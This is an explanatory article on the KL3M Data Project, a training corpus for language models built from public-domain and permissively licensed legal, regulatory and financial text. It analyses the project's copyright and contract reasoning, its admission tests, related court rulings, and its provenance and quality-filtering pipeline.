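# The KL3M Data Project: a copyright-clean corpus for training language models

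## Where the project came from and the legal risk it answers

The KL3M Data Project is a public collection of text for training large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The Institute for the Advancement of Legal and Ethical AI (ALEA Institute), a US non-profit, released it in April 2025 along with the software that gathers and processes the text. The collection holds about 132 million documents from 16 sources, mostly company filings, court records and US government publications. The name, pronounced "Clem", comes from "Kelvin Legal Large Language Model". Its makers, Michael Bommarito, Jillian Bommarito and Daniel Martin Katz, work in law and legal technology, and they approached training data by asking who might sue over it. Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025) wrote in *The KL3M Data Project* that practically every large language model has learned from text of uncertain legal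 status, which exposes developers and users to claims of copyright infringement and breach of contract.

A language model gets most of its ability from pretraining, a very large first stage of training in which it learns to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word. Developers measure a collection of text (a corpus) by the number of tokens it contains. Pretraining can take trillions of tokens, and the web is the easiest place to find that much text. Many early models relied on Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. Scrapers, programs that copy pages in bulk, pick up news articles, blog posts and forum threads along with everything else.

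Most of that text belongs to someone. Copyright arises automatically when a person writes something original, and it gives the author control over copying for a limited term. A work is in the public domain if copyright never arose, it has expired or the owner gave it up. Copying anything else requires permission or a legal exception. Permission is usually a licence, which may carry conditions such as crediting the author. Many websites also post terms of service, a contract that visitors supposedly accept by using the site. The main exception in US law is fair use, which judges decide by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. A use that gives the material a new purpose, which courts call "transformative", is more likely to qualify.

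### From a commercial product to a public corpus

The project began as a product for law firms. Katz and Michael Bommarito co-founded 273 Ventures in 2022, with Jillian Bommarito as chief risk officer. The founders had earlier built LexPredict, a legal AI and consulting business that the law company Elevate bought in 2018, according to the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi.

In August 2023, 273 Ventures launched the Kelvin Legal DataPack, a dataset of more than 150 billion tokens of legal, regulatory and financial text. It drew on sources such as EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's database of company filings, and PACER, the federal courts' records system. The founders had in mind a class action against OpenAI over its use of books, which the comedian Sarah Silverman had recently joined. Law firms needed to know that training data "isn't going to bite them", Michael Bommarito told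 Legal IT Insider in *273 Ventures launches first large-scale legal dataset for building compliant AI models*. The founders expected firms to combine the dataset with their own documents and train their own models.

The company also trained models on the data. In late February 2024 it released two small ones, with 170 million and 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and it trained another with 3.7 billion. On 20 March 2024, KL3M became the first language model to receive a certificate from Fairly Trained, a non-profit that the former Stability AI executive Ed Newton-Rex had founded earlier that year. OpenAI had recently told the UK House of Lords that nobody could train today's leading models without copyrighted material. VentureBeat (2024) presented KL3M as a challenge to that claim, or at least to the idea that nobody could train a useful model without such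 material. KL3M is a fair challenge only to the second idea, since a model with 1.7 billion parameters was far from the leading models even then.

To get the certificate, a company applies for a review and must show that its training data was obtained under a contract with someone entitled to license it, or is in the public domain or under an open licence. VentureBeat reported that fees ranged from $150 up front and $500 a year to $500 up front and $6,000 a year. The certificate is a private organisation's judgment about where the data came from, and it does not bind a court. It covers the 2024 models and predates the corpus, which the ALEA Institute published a year later.

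273 Ventures then donated the models to the institute but kept the software used for the original data collection and training. According to the ALEA Institute's *kl3m-003-3.7b Model* page, the institute began building an improved, open-source replacement. The 2025 release grew out of that work. The same page says the institute believes the model's training data is entirely in the public domain, but released the model under a licence requiring attribution in case anyone later determines otherwise.

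### The argument about copyright and contract

The argument in The KL3M Data Project starts with the fact that fair use is a defence, so a developer usually finds out whether it applies only after someone has sued and a judge or jury has looked at the particular facts. A win for one developer may not help another whose data or model differs. The law also varies by country. Bommarito and colleagues cite a count of more than forty countries with provisions for fair use or fair dealing (a related exception, common in Commonwealth countries). Those countries hold over a third of the world's population, and the majority live under other rules. A company that offers a model worldwide therefore cannot be sure in advance that its training was lawful everywhere.

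The authors expected the legal ambiguity to last for years because they did not think legislators would resolve it soon. A statute would need support from both parties and both chambers of Congress, and they thought it would probably also require renegotiating international copyright treaties. Some companies that plead fair use are also buying licences, which the authors took as an acknowledgment of creators' property rights. That inference seems weak, because a company can buy a licence for convenient access or to avoid a lawsuit without conceding anything.

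Contract claims are a separate risk. Terms of service may forbid scraping, commercial use or AI training, and open licences may require credit to the author or the release of adapted works on the same terms. Bommarito and colleagues argue that a developer who ignores such conditions may be in breach of contract even if copyright law allows the copying, because fair use is a defence only to infringement. The reach of these contract claims depends on preemption, the doctrine under which federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that cover the same ground. Bommarito and colleagues acknowledge that most academics favour preemption here, but cite a 2017 article by the legal scholar Guy Rub, who surveyed 279 cases and found that judges mostly let contract claims stand.

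If both risks are real, the safest text to train on needs no fair use defence and carries no awkward conditions. "The KL3M Data Project" sets out three tests for finding such text.

The KL3M Data Project also argues on moral grounds that developers have taken creators' work without consent or payment, and that many aim to build systems that will displace those same people. It calls for AI development based on consent and "positive legal rights", meaning rights that existing law already grants. These two ideals do not always coincide. Fair use is part of existing law, so a developer who wins on fair use has acted legally even without creators' consent. Consent also plays little part in much of KL3M. Companies file reports in EDGAR, for example, because securities law requires them to.

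### Fair use in court since April 2025

Bommarito and colleagues supported their forecast with three lawsuits. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, a district court had rejected a fair use defence in February 2025. *Kadrey v. Meta* and *The New York Times v. Microsoft* had survived early motions to dismiss, which means only that the judges thought the complaints deserved a hearing. *ROSS* was the only one of the three with a decision on fair use. It concerned a legal search tool, and the judge had noted that the case did not involve generative AI, the kind that writes new text.

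Two California rulings in June 2025 favored AI developers. Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's use of copyrighted books to train its Claude models was fair use, but let the authors' claims over pirated copies proceed toward trial, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025). Two days later, Meta won a narrower ruling from Judge Vince Chhabria in *Kadrey* because the authors had not shown enough harm to the market for their books. Chhabria warned that such copying will often be illegal.

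Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. The settlement had preliminary approval by the time the Daily Journal published *Judge rejects Anthropic's bid to dismiss music labels' AI copyright suit* (2025), and *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports that final approval came in July 2026. The sum shows how expensive careless collection can be, and it makes the KL3M project's practice of recording where each document came from look prudent. But the settlement gives less support to the project's refusal to rely on fair use at all, because Anthropic paid over how it had obtained the books, after Alsup had already approved the training itself.

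On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit decided the ROSS case, issuing the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. ROSS had built its tool with material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors add to court decisions on Thomson Reuters's Westlaw service. The court held that the headnotes are copyrightable and upheld the finding of infringement. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), objected that the court had misapplied merger, the doctrine that denies protection where an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The objection has some force for headnotes, which restate law that nobody owns.

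The authors' best precedent thus survived, but the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Copyright lawyers still expected others to test its reasoning in the pending AI suits almost immediately. Those suits include the combined cases of authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft, which were still undecided in November 2026, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. Music publishers are also suing Anthropic over song lyrics, and at a hearing the judge called the company's fair use arguments "slippery", Law360 reported in *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

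So the prediction of lasting uncertainty has held. Even Anthropic told investors, in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 for its public share offering, that courts had not authoritatively resolved how some copyright doctrines and open-source licence terms apply to AI training. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes the passage. In April 2025, the authors' choice of cases gave the impression that the courts were turning against developers. That impression has weakened, because a developer who trains a generative model on lawfully acquired books can now cite two favourable district court rulings.

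The argument for fair use is also stronger than the paper acknowledges. Its defenders hold that training serves a different purpose from the original text, because a model extracts patterns to produce new text, and they compare training with the copying that search engines have done for decades. Bommarito and colleagues answer that indexing pages for search differs substantially from collecting them wholesale for training. The disagreement depends largely on whether the model substitutes for the works it copied. A search engine sends readers to the page it has copied, whereas a language model may give them less reason to visit it. The threat to the market was easy to see in the ROSS case because ROSS was building a rival to Westlaw, but it is much harder to prove that a general chatbot threatens the market for a single novel.

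### Contract claims against AI developers

The Copyright Act displaces a state-law claim if the claim concerns the kind of material copyright covers and asserts a right equivalent to one copyright grants. A claim can survive if it contains an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim, and many courts have treated a contractual promise as such an element.

In *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, decided in May 2024, Alsup asked whether a website's terms conflicted with the aims of federal copyright policy, rather than looking for an extra element. X, the social network, had sued a company that scraped public posts and sold the data. According to a later order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, he concluded that copyright law displaced the claims over scraping and selling, while the claims over access to X's systems failed for other reasons.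 A guest author on Eric Goldman's blog, in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, welcomed this as finally the right question. The approach is appealing because X did not own its users' posts. If its terms could forbid copying them, a platform could create something like a private copyright in other people's writing, with no fair use exception. The law firm Skadden (2024) called the decision arguably a significant departure from earlier case law. The KL3M paper, published eleven months after the decision, does not discuss it.

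The reasoning could also apply to open licences. In *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues*, Meeker (2024) compared them with terms of service, because both are standard terms that one party sets for many users, and the party suing may not be the author. Creative Commons licences raise a further difficulty for the KL3M authors, because version 4.0 does not require users to comply with the licence where a copyright exception covers their use. A developer who wins on fair use therefore also has a good defence to a contract claim over text under those terms.

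Other courts have been more favourable to the view in the KL3M paper. In 2024, a judge refused to dismiss programmers' claims that the developers of AI code-generation tools had breached open-source licences, as the National Law Review reported in *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case*.

The closest test is Reddit's suit against Anthropic. Reddit alleges that Anthropic violated its user agreement by scraping its forums to train Claude, but it did not bring a copyright claim. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really a copyright dispute. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent it back to state court. She held that the agreement's limits on commercial scraping went beyond the rights that copyright protects, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026).

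This closely fits the prediction in *The KL3M Data Project*, but it decides only which court hears the case. Federal judges must send a case back to state court if they have any doubt about their jurisdiction, and Thompson's statements about the contract rest on allegations that Anthropic had not yet had to answer, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*. Anthropic raised preemption again in the state court. At a hearing in August 2026, the judge seemed receptive to Reddit's argument about its users' privacy but did not indicate how he would rule, Miller (2026) reported in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*.

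A federal court in New York has dismissed some of Reddit's state-law claims against the scraping company SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity. It held that copyright law displaced the claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition, but Reddit had not pleaded breach of contract. The court let most of Reddit's claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act proceed, on the theory that the defendants had evaded Google's technical barriers against bots, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). Scraping can thus create liability by a route that *The KL3M Data Project* gives little attention. The paper is right to treat breach of contract as a live risk, although none of these rulings held an AI developer liable for it.

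### Who can afford permission

Another objection is that if developers must license what they train on, smaller companies may be unable to pay for licences that the richest can afford. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a related argument in June 2026 against a California bill that would require developers to list the copyrighted works they use. In a post that Techdirt republished, Joe Mullin wrote that large companies would hire lawyers and compliance staff, while some small developers would not even try. Mullin was writing about disclosure, but the cost of negotiating and paying for licences seems likely to put small developers at a similar disadvantage.

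Bommarito and colleagues doubt that fair compensation would slow innovation much, given how much money is going into AI. They also mention compulsory licensing, under which developers could use works at a set price without negotiating with each owner. This argument is more convincing for OpenAI than for a university laboratory. For small developers, the better answer is KL3M itself, which costs nothing to license. It is only a partial answer, because the authors accept that the corpus may not cover every use and suggest combining it with selected licensed content, which would cost money.

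## The three tests that decide what is admitted

Bommarito and colleagues use three tests, applied in order, to decide which texts to admit, and call them the KL3M Data Protocol. A text gets in if it was free of copyright from the start, has since entered the public domain, or has a licence that leaves developers free enough to train on it. They wanted criteria that developers could check without waiting for a judge or jury. They evaluated hundreds of sources this way and chose 16 to begin with.

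### How the tests work

Test 1 covers text that never had copyright, which is mostly the work of the US federal government. Section 105 of the Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. § 105) makes protection "under this title" unavailable for what federal officers and employees write as part of their jobs, so that work is in the public domain from the start. There are a few exceptions, such as some academic publications by military academy teachers. The test also covers official legal texts such as statutes, court decisions and public ordinances. US courts have denied copyright in the law itself since *Wheaton v. Peters* in 1834, so that people can freely read the rules that govern them. The Supreme Court returned to this principle, known as the government edicts doctrine, in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* in 2020.

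If copyright did arise, the authors check under Test 2 whether it has ended. The term may have expired, or the owner may have waived copyright with a standard document called CC0. They also count patents as public domain, because the US Patent and Trademark Office describes patent text and drawings as "typically not subject to copyright restrictions". Finally, they think a copyrighted work may enter the public domain if it is included in the Federal Depository Library Program, through which libraries give the public access to government publications.

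Anything still under copyright goes to Test 3, where the authors read the licence or terms of use and consider five factors:

- whether it permits commercial use;
- whether it allows derivative works, meaning new works based on the original;
- whether it imposes share-alike obligations, which require people to release adapted works on the same terms;
- whether a developer can reasonably satisfy any requirement to credit the source;
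- whether it forbids machine learning, scraping or AI training.

The authors give these factors no weights, so the outcome depends on their judgment.

The protocol usually skips this reading of the terms for text that passes Test 1 or Test 2. Bommarito and colleagues reason that most contractual restrictions have no basis without a valid copyright. That is hard to reconcile with their argument that a contract can bind a developer even where copyright law allows the copying. If a private website hosted books from the 1890s under terms that forbid scraping, a developer who accepted those terms and scraped the books might face a contract claim even though the books are out of copyright. Skipping the terms probably matters little for official government sites, but it could matter to anyone who applies the protocol more widely.

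### Four worked examples

A federal regulation is the easiest case. Agency officials wrote it as part of their jobs, so it passes Test 1 and does not need the other two tests.

A private author wrote *Black's Law Dictionary* and held a copyright in it, so it fails Test 1. But the copyright in the 1910 second edition has expired, so that edition passes Test 2. The KL3M Data Project uses it instead of a recent edition, on the grounds that many legal definitions have stayed the same for centuries.

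The Official Journal of the European Union, which publishes EU laws and notices, fails both of these tests because § 105 covers only the US government and the text has not entered the public domain. It passes Test 3 and is admitted because a 2011 European Commission decision allows people to reuse the text if they acknowledge the source, which a developer can do by crediting a single institution.

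A Wikipedia article also reaches Test 3, because its contributors hold copyright in what they wrote. Its licence permits commercial use and adaptation but requires attribution and share-alike, so the project excludes it.

The table below groups the sources by the legal basis that the authors claim. They count 16 sources but list only 15.

| Source | Why it gets in | Legal basis claimed |
|---|---|---|
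| Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, Federal Register, GovInfo, Regulations.gov, federal websites | Free of copyright at creation | 17 U.S.C. § 105 |
| US Code, court dockets | Free of copyright at creation | 17 U.S.C. § 105; government edicts doctrine |
| Caselaw Access Project (court decisions) | Free of copyright at creation | Government edicts doctrine |
| RECAP Archive, RECAP Documents (federal court records) | Free at creation and dedicated to the public domain | 17 U.S.C. § 105; CC0 dedication by the Free Law Project |
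| US patents | Entered the public domain | Patent office terms of use; 37 CFR 1.71 |
| Federal Depository Library Program | Entered the public domain | 44 U.S.C. § 1911 |
| EU Official Journal | Permissive licence | Decision 2011/833/EU |
| UK legislation | Permissive licence | Open Government Licence v3.0 |
| SEC EDGAR | Sufficient rights despite copyright | Securities law disclosure requirements |

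### The rules for Creative Commons licences

Much of the open text on the web carries a standard licence from the non-profit Creative Commons. The authors have a fixed rule for each:

- **CC0**, a full waiver of rights, is always in.
- **CC BY**, which requires credit to the creator, is in only where giving credit is practical, as with the EU.
- **CC BY-SA** adds share-alike and is always out. In the authors' view, it would force developers to release their models on the same terms.
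- **CC BY-NC** forbids commercial use and is always out, because most language models have commercial applications.
- **CC BY-ND** forbids derivative works and is always out. The authors see no technical way to honour that ban, since a model learns patterns from its training text and generates new text from them.

Licences that combine these restrictions are out as well.

The rules on share-alike, non-commercial and no-derivatives text fit the cautious guidance that Creative Commons gives to developers who want to minimise risk. It advises them to leave no-derivatives text out of training, keep every stage non-commercial if they use non-commercial text, and put models based on share-alike text under the same licence. But Creative Commons warns that following this advice will probably mean doing more than the law or the licences require. It is also less strict about credit than the KL3M project,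 and suggests that a link to the source of the training dataset could be enough. If so, the project could admit much more CC BY text than it does.

### The Wikipedia case

The KL3M corpus leaves out Wikipedia, which has long been a staple of training data. The KL3M team had asked the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the encyclopedia, for permission to train on it, and the foundation replied to Michael Bommarito on 22 March 2024. The KL3M paper cites Jillian Bommarito's account, *Wikimedia Says No to LLM Training*, published that year.

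According to Bommarito and colleagues, the Foundation answered that a developer could not comply just by giving customers a general notice. The notice would have to reach everyone who received the content, and later users would also have to respect the attribution and share-alike conditions. Many AI companies might already be failing to do so.

"The KL3M Data Project" concludes that nobody could realistically comply with Wikipedia's licence as Wikimedia interprets it. A developer can easily publish a list of training sources, but the paper says attribution might require naming the particular articles behind each output, which it calls difficult and expensive, "if not impossible". Statistically comparing outputs with the training text would need costly infrastructure, and it would credit some of the wrong articles and miss some of the right ones. The share-alike requirement also conflicts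 with the licences that companies normally use for models. The paper acknowledges that Wikimedia's interpretation is not the final word, but the project left Wikipedia out to avoid burdening anyone who used its data.

The full reply is friendlier than the title of Jillian Bommarito's account suggests. Eloísa Granado of Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's paid data service for large companies, wrote the reply. Michael Bommarito, as mjbommar, posted it in *Clarification regarding Wiki content* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Granado had consulted the legal department but stressed that the email was not legal advice. Granado offered to discuss solutions and did not refuse, writing that the complexity was high but "ultimately not-a-barrier" for the companies that Enterprise already helped with training.

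The remark about later users also had a narrower context. The lawyers were worried about the team's plan for a "fully public-domain database", because people who received Wikipedia text in it would still have to follow Wikipedia's licence. That is a good reason not to call a dataset containing Wikipedia public domain, but it does not settle what the licence requires of a model.

Granado also wrote that a reuser can in theory credit Wikipedia as the single author of an article that dozens of people wrote. The KL3M Data Project accepts CC BY text when it can credit one institution, so attribution alone seems a weak reason to exclude Wikipedia, and the share-alike requirement is a better one.

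A clear yes from the Foundation would not have settled the matter either, because the volunteers own the copyright in their contributions. Clayoquot and Bayer (2025) make this point in *Wikipedia's political bias; "Ethical" LLMs accede to copyright owners' demands*, an article in The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper. They also quote a March 2023 legal analysis in which the Foundation thought it "more likely than not" that US fair use would cover training, though with significant uncertainty. The KL3M paper does not mention that analysis.

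In November 2025 the Foundation asked AI developers to credit Wikipedia's contributors and to pay for Enterprise instead of scraping, according to *Wikipedia tells AI companies to stop scraping and start paying* (Çıtak, 2025). Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are among the companies that have since announced deals. They are paying for access to the data, since Enterprise charges no licence fees and more than 99.9% of what it supplies already carries a Creative Commons licence (The Signpost, 2025). Granado had also told the KL3M team that text from Enterprise stays under its original licence. A contract with Enterprise would therefore not have removed the share-alike condition.

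The wider debate has moved in a similar direction. In *Mining the commons*, Khattar and Kostakis (2026) call mass scraping of Wikipedia "legally fine, but not ethically", and want AI companies to pay a levy. In *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026) argue for new norms of attribution and reciprocity. Wikimedia's Swiss branch commissioned their white paper, but it is not an official position of the Wikimedia Foundation.

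### Whether share-alike reaches a trained model

The KL3M Data Project assumes that training on share-alike text puts the model under share-alike terms. Creative Commons is much less sure. Its licence conditions do not bind a developer whose fair use defence succeeds. They also do not apply in the EU if the training is covered by the exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text.

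Creative Commons explains that even where permission is needed, the attribution and share-alike conditions apply only when someone publicly shares the work or an adaptation of it. A company could train a model and keep it private without having to meet them. The conditions might apply if the company released the model and the model counted as an adaptation, which is more plausible if it can reproduce passages it has memorised.

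Creative Commons' *Understanding CC Licenses and AI Training* (2025) concluded that copyright often permits training, which limits when licence conditions apply. Its *Update on CC Signals* (2026) described the law as uneven and often unclear, and said the conditions do not apply in many cases but might in others. Clayoquot and Bayer cite others who doubt that share-alike has much force in AI training, including Andrés Guadamuz, a law scholar at the University of Sussex, and two scholars at the University of Amsterdam.

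The legal article *Generative AI and Creative Commons Licences* gives the KL3M authors more support. It identifies two concepts in the licences, "adapted material" and "technical modification", that could extend share-alike to trained models, datasets and some outputs. But it also concludes that copyright exceptions leave share-alike with only a marginal role unless owners formally reserve their rights, as EU law allows.

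Excluding Wikipedia therefore makes sense for a corpus meant to spare its users such questions. But The KL3M Data Project goes too far in claiming that datasets such as The Pile, and models trained on them, are "generally in breach" of Wikipedia's licence. It cites no court ruling that establishes this, and the organisation that wrote the licence does not read it so broadly.

Other projects have admitted share-alike text. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, included Wikipedia in a dataset of public domain and openly licensed text, then trained two models on it. They released the models under the Apache licence, which has no share-alike condition. Clayoquot and Bayer accuse them of hypocrisy for treating reliance on fair use as ethically suspect when they would probably need it to justify ignoring Wikipedia's terms. The KL3M Data Project avoids that criticism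 by excluding share-alike text.

### Where the legal bases are weakest

A text can carry little risk of a lawsuit and still be under copyright, because its owner may be happy for people to copy it or may never find out. Bommarito and colleagues acknowledge that no approach can guarantee "complete immunity" from legal challenges, and claim only to have reduced the risk substantially. Several of their sources illustrate why that claim is easier to defend than the claim that nobody owns the text.

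EDGAR, the largest source, is the clearest example. The KL3M Data Project classes EDGAR filings as still under copyright but treats the public's rights under securities law and EDGAR's terms as sufficient. It does not quote those terms or apply its five factors to them. A law that makes a company publish a report does not obviously give everyone else permission to copy and adapt it. A single filing can also contain tens or hundreds of separate documents, some of which outsiders may have written. The practical risk seems low, because companies have little reason to sue over the copying of reports they want investors to read, but the legal basis needs more explanation than the paper gives.

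Court records raise a different problem, because Section 105 covers what federal judges write, but a brief by a private lawyer is not a work of the US government. *The KL3M Data Project* also relies on a CC0 dedication by the Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs the RECAP archive. The non-profit can give up its own rights in the collection, but not a lawyer's rights in a brief. Kandpal and colleagues describe the same problem with large web datasets, where an open licence on the collection does not change who owns the documents in it. Open Source Initiative's *Building Public Data for LLMs* makes the same distinction, although it also lists the Free Law Project among public-domain sources.

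Regulations.gov contains a similar mixture, because agencies publish proposed rules there and members of the public submit comments. Section 105 covers the agencies' documents but not comments from companies or private citizens. The KL3M Data Project cites Section 105 for the whole source.

The argument for the depository libraries rests on 44 U.S.C. § 1911, which requires them to make government publications available for the "free use of the general public". The quoted passage imposes a duty on libraries and does not mention copyright, so it reads more naturally as a rule about access. This weakness probably affects few documents, because most government publications would pass Test 1 anyway. It matters for works by outside authors, which are the ones the argument is meant to free for use.

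The difficulty with patents is the word "typically" in the patent office's statement. 37 CFR 1.71, the regulation the paper cites, allows applicants to include copyright notices in their patents. A single rule for the whole source would miss those exceptions.

Even a document that is plainly in the public domain may quote copyrighted text, which stays under copyright when a federal agency quotes it. Kandpal and colleagues warn that their data may include passages from copyrighted books quoted in US government publications. The same caution applies to KL3M, which draws on some of the same government sources.

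The KL3M Data Project is confusing on UK law. It states that the Open Government Licence and the Open Justice Licence restrict computational analysis in ways that would complicate training, yet it admits UK legislation under the Open Government Licence and describes that licence as compatible with CC BY. The restriction probably belongs only to the Open Justice Licence, which covers court judgments and is the only one of the two for which the paper gives a reference. If so, the legislation can stay in the corpus, but the statement that the Open Government Licence restricts computational analysis needs correcting.

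Copyright abroad is harder to deal with, because § 105 rules out protection only under US law. Another country could in principle protect the same US government document. Bommarito and colleagues note that many countries give the public less freedom to use government works, but their tests do not require a check for each country where a developer might use the data. One of their main objections to fair use is that it varies from country to country, but so does the copyright status of government works, which much of their corpus relies on.

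## How documents are stored, traced and prepared for training

Bommarito and colleagues mostly applied the three tests to whole sources, so they could have misjudged individual documents. To let outsiders check each document's legal status, their software keeps the original file, the text extracted from it and a version already split into tokens, with links between them.

### One handbook, from PDF to tokens

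The KL3M Data Project illustrates the process with the *Northeastern Loggers' Handbook*, a 168-page US government manual from 1951 obtained through the Federal Depository Library Program.

The software first saves the original PDF in compressed form, along with the address it came from, its format and size, an ID and a note on its legal status. It also saves a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. If anyone alters the file, the hash no longer matches. The handbook's record also includes library catalogue data, such as its creator, date, subject headings and number in the classification system for US government publications (A 1.76:6).

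The software then extracts the text, using optical character recognition (OCR) if the pages are only images. Where possible, it produces Markdown, a simple notation that preserves headings and tables. Otherwise, it uses other methods. The paper's abridged example for the handbook shows plain text. The new file records the storage path of the original PDF and whether the extraction worked.

Finally, the software turns the text into tokens and stores them as numbers in Parquet, a file format that training programs can read quickly. The ALEA Institute's *KL3M Data Project* page for the depository library set lists 279,093 records, each with an identifier, source name, format, tokens and score. The identifier is normally the path of the original file, so a user can trace a row of tokens back to that file.

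An auditor who doubts a record can follow that path, recompute the hash to check whether the file has changed since the project collected it, and rerun the extraction, even if the government website has disappeared. The catalogue data may be more useful than the licence note for determining copyright status. The "A" in the handbook's number stands for the Department of Agriculture, which suggests that federal employees wrote it. If so, it was never under copyright in the US, and the weaker argument about depository libraries is unnecessary.

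The licence note records only the project's view. For example, the RECAP Documents set includes an opinion by a Pennsylvania state court. That opinion is free to use under the government edicts doctrine, but an auditor would not learn this from the project's stated legal bases for the set, which are Section 105 and the Free Law Project's dedication.

Some records are harder to trace. One record in a sample of 10 million that the institute later released is a question and answer about how a federal seed law defines germination. Its identifier is a random string instead of a file path, so a program could not use it to find the source, as it can for the handbook. A person could still find the source because the answer cites the statute.

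Good records of the training data do not solve the problem of attribution, which Bommarito and colleagues raised when they rejected Wikipedia. Once a developer has trained a model on the handbook, no record connects a sentence in the model's output to a page about felling trees.

### Why one filing can become many documents

EDGAR filings often contain many documents. One example is the S-1, the form a company files before it sells shares to the public. The software extracts each document individually from these filings and from government agencies' ZIP files.

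The software may also keep several versions of one document. In the RECAP data, the same court filing can appear as both plain text and Markdown, and one bankruptcy docket appears in three data formats. The project keeps every version if converting between formats would lose information, or if more than one extraction program was used to check quality. This is reasonable for an archive, but a developer who trained on everything would train the model on some texts two or three times. The paper does not describe removing duplicates.

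In April 2025 the collection had 132.3 million original documents (about 28 terabytes), 85.7 million extracted files and 95.7 million Parquet records. There were fewer files and records than originals, even though documents are split during processing, because the project had not finished processing them. Most of the backlog was in EDGAR, which had 74.1 million originals but only 30.5 million extracted files and 44.8 million Parquet records. The other sources together had about 95% as many extracted files as originals. The KL3M Data Project attributes the delays to the cost of processing (especially OCR), the project's priorities and the rate at which new documents arrive.

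### The quality filters

Old scans can produce poor text. In the 10-million-record sample, a 1940 letter from the Texas attorney general has "ATrORNEY" for "Attorney" and "EoEorable" for "Honorable". The KL3M team wrote two filters to find documents like this.

One of them measures many features of a text, including line lengths, the share of capital letters and punctuation, repetition, and token entropy, which is how varied and unpredictable the tokens are. It compares these with values from high-quality legal documents and combines the differences into a weighted score. A high score marks an unusual document, which a developer can drop or send for review. The paper doesn't give the weights or a cut-off.

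The simpler filter looks only at stop words, such as "the" and "of", and at formatting tokens. If pᵢ is the frequency of one of these tokens in the document and qᵢ is its frequency in a control set, the distance between them is:

d = √Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Suppose "the" makes up 6% of the tokens in the control set but only 1% in a badly scanned page, because the software misread it as "thc" or "tbe". That word alone adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the sum. A clean page of ordinary prose would have a distance close to zero.

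Both methods test whether a document resembles the control text, so they can misjudge a good document that does not. A table of timber volumes, for example, has few stop words. Median entropy also ranges from 6.24 bits for court dockets to 8.08 for the depository library set, so a single cut-off could treat some sources unfairly. The EU's Official Journal adds text in several languages, and the KL3M Data Project did not run language detection across the whole collection.

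Neither filter screens for personal data, and the paper describes no other step that removes it. Federal court rules require lawyers to shorten Social Security numbers and replace children's names with initials, but filings still name the parties and may describe their debts, illnesses or alleged crimes. Bommarito and colleagues list data privacy among the legal issues around language models but concentrate on copyright and contract as the most material and manageable risks. The label "copyright-clean" therefore doesn't cover privacy, and anyone who trains on the court records should consider filtering them first.

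### What the corpus contains

The shares in this table come from the authors' token estimates.

| Source | Original documents (millions) | Estimated tokens (billions) | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC EDGAR | 74.1 | 975.3 | 72.3% |
| GovInfo | 15.3 | 87.2 | 6.5% |
| US patents | 6.6 | 81.6 | 6.0% |
| RECAP Archive | 16.8 | 65.3 | 4.8% |
| EU Official Journal | 1.4 | 52.4 | 3.9% |
| Federal websites | 3.2 | 22.2 | 1.7% |
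| Caselaw Access Project | 6.9 | 16.7 | 1.2% |
| Federal Register | 3.4 | 14.8 | 1.1% |
| Seven other sources | 4.7 | 32.9 | 2.4% |
| **Total** | **132.3** | **1,348.4** | **100%** |

Almost three quarters of the tokens come from company filings, and about 0.6% come from the depository library set, which includes the loggers' handbook. The material is still varied, as Bommarito and colleagues emphasise, and includes advice on cooking turducken safely and protocols for testing vitamins.

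The KL3M Data Project estimated the total number of tokens by tokenising a snapshot of 57.8 million documents, about 60% of the Parquet records, and scaling up the result for each source. It also offers a curated, training-ready snapshot of 579.8 billion tokens, 43% of the estimated total.

The paper's abstract refers to "trillions of tokens", while its table adds up to 1.35 trillion. According to the paper, the total is probably two to three times larger if it includes low-quality PDFs and formats such as XBRL, a system of machine-readable tags for financial figures. That would be roughly 2.7 to 4 trillion tokens, but few developers would want much of the extra text, so 1.35 trillion is the more useful number for planning a training run.

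The sixteenth source, missing from the paper's list of legal bases, is probably "Edgar-Agreements", which appears only in the entropy table. This source probably consists of contracts attached to EDGAR filings, which the paper sometimes counts separately.

Long documents help teach a model to keep track of a long text. The KL3M Data Project reports a mean length of 6,237 tokens and a median of 1,855 across about 44 million documents, excluding the EU material. Of these documents, 17.5% have at least 8,000 tokens and 2.4% have at least 32,000.

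They probably exclude EDGAR and GovInfo too, since neither has a row in the table of lengths. Weighting the averages of the twelve listed sources by their numbers of Parquet records gives about 6,200 tokens, very close to the reported mean. Dividing estimated tokens by records gives about 21,800 tokens per record for EDGAR and about 14,100 for the whole corpus. The typical filing thus seems to be much longer than the published average, although these figures are estimates derived from other estimates.

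### The KL3M tokenizers

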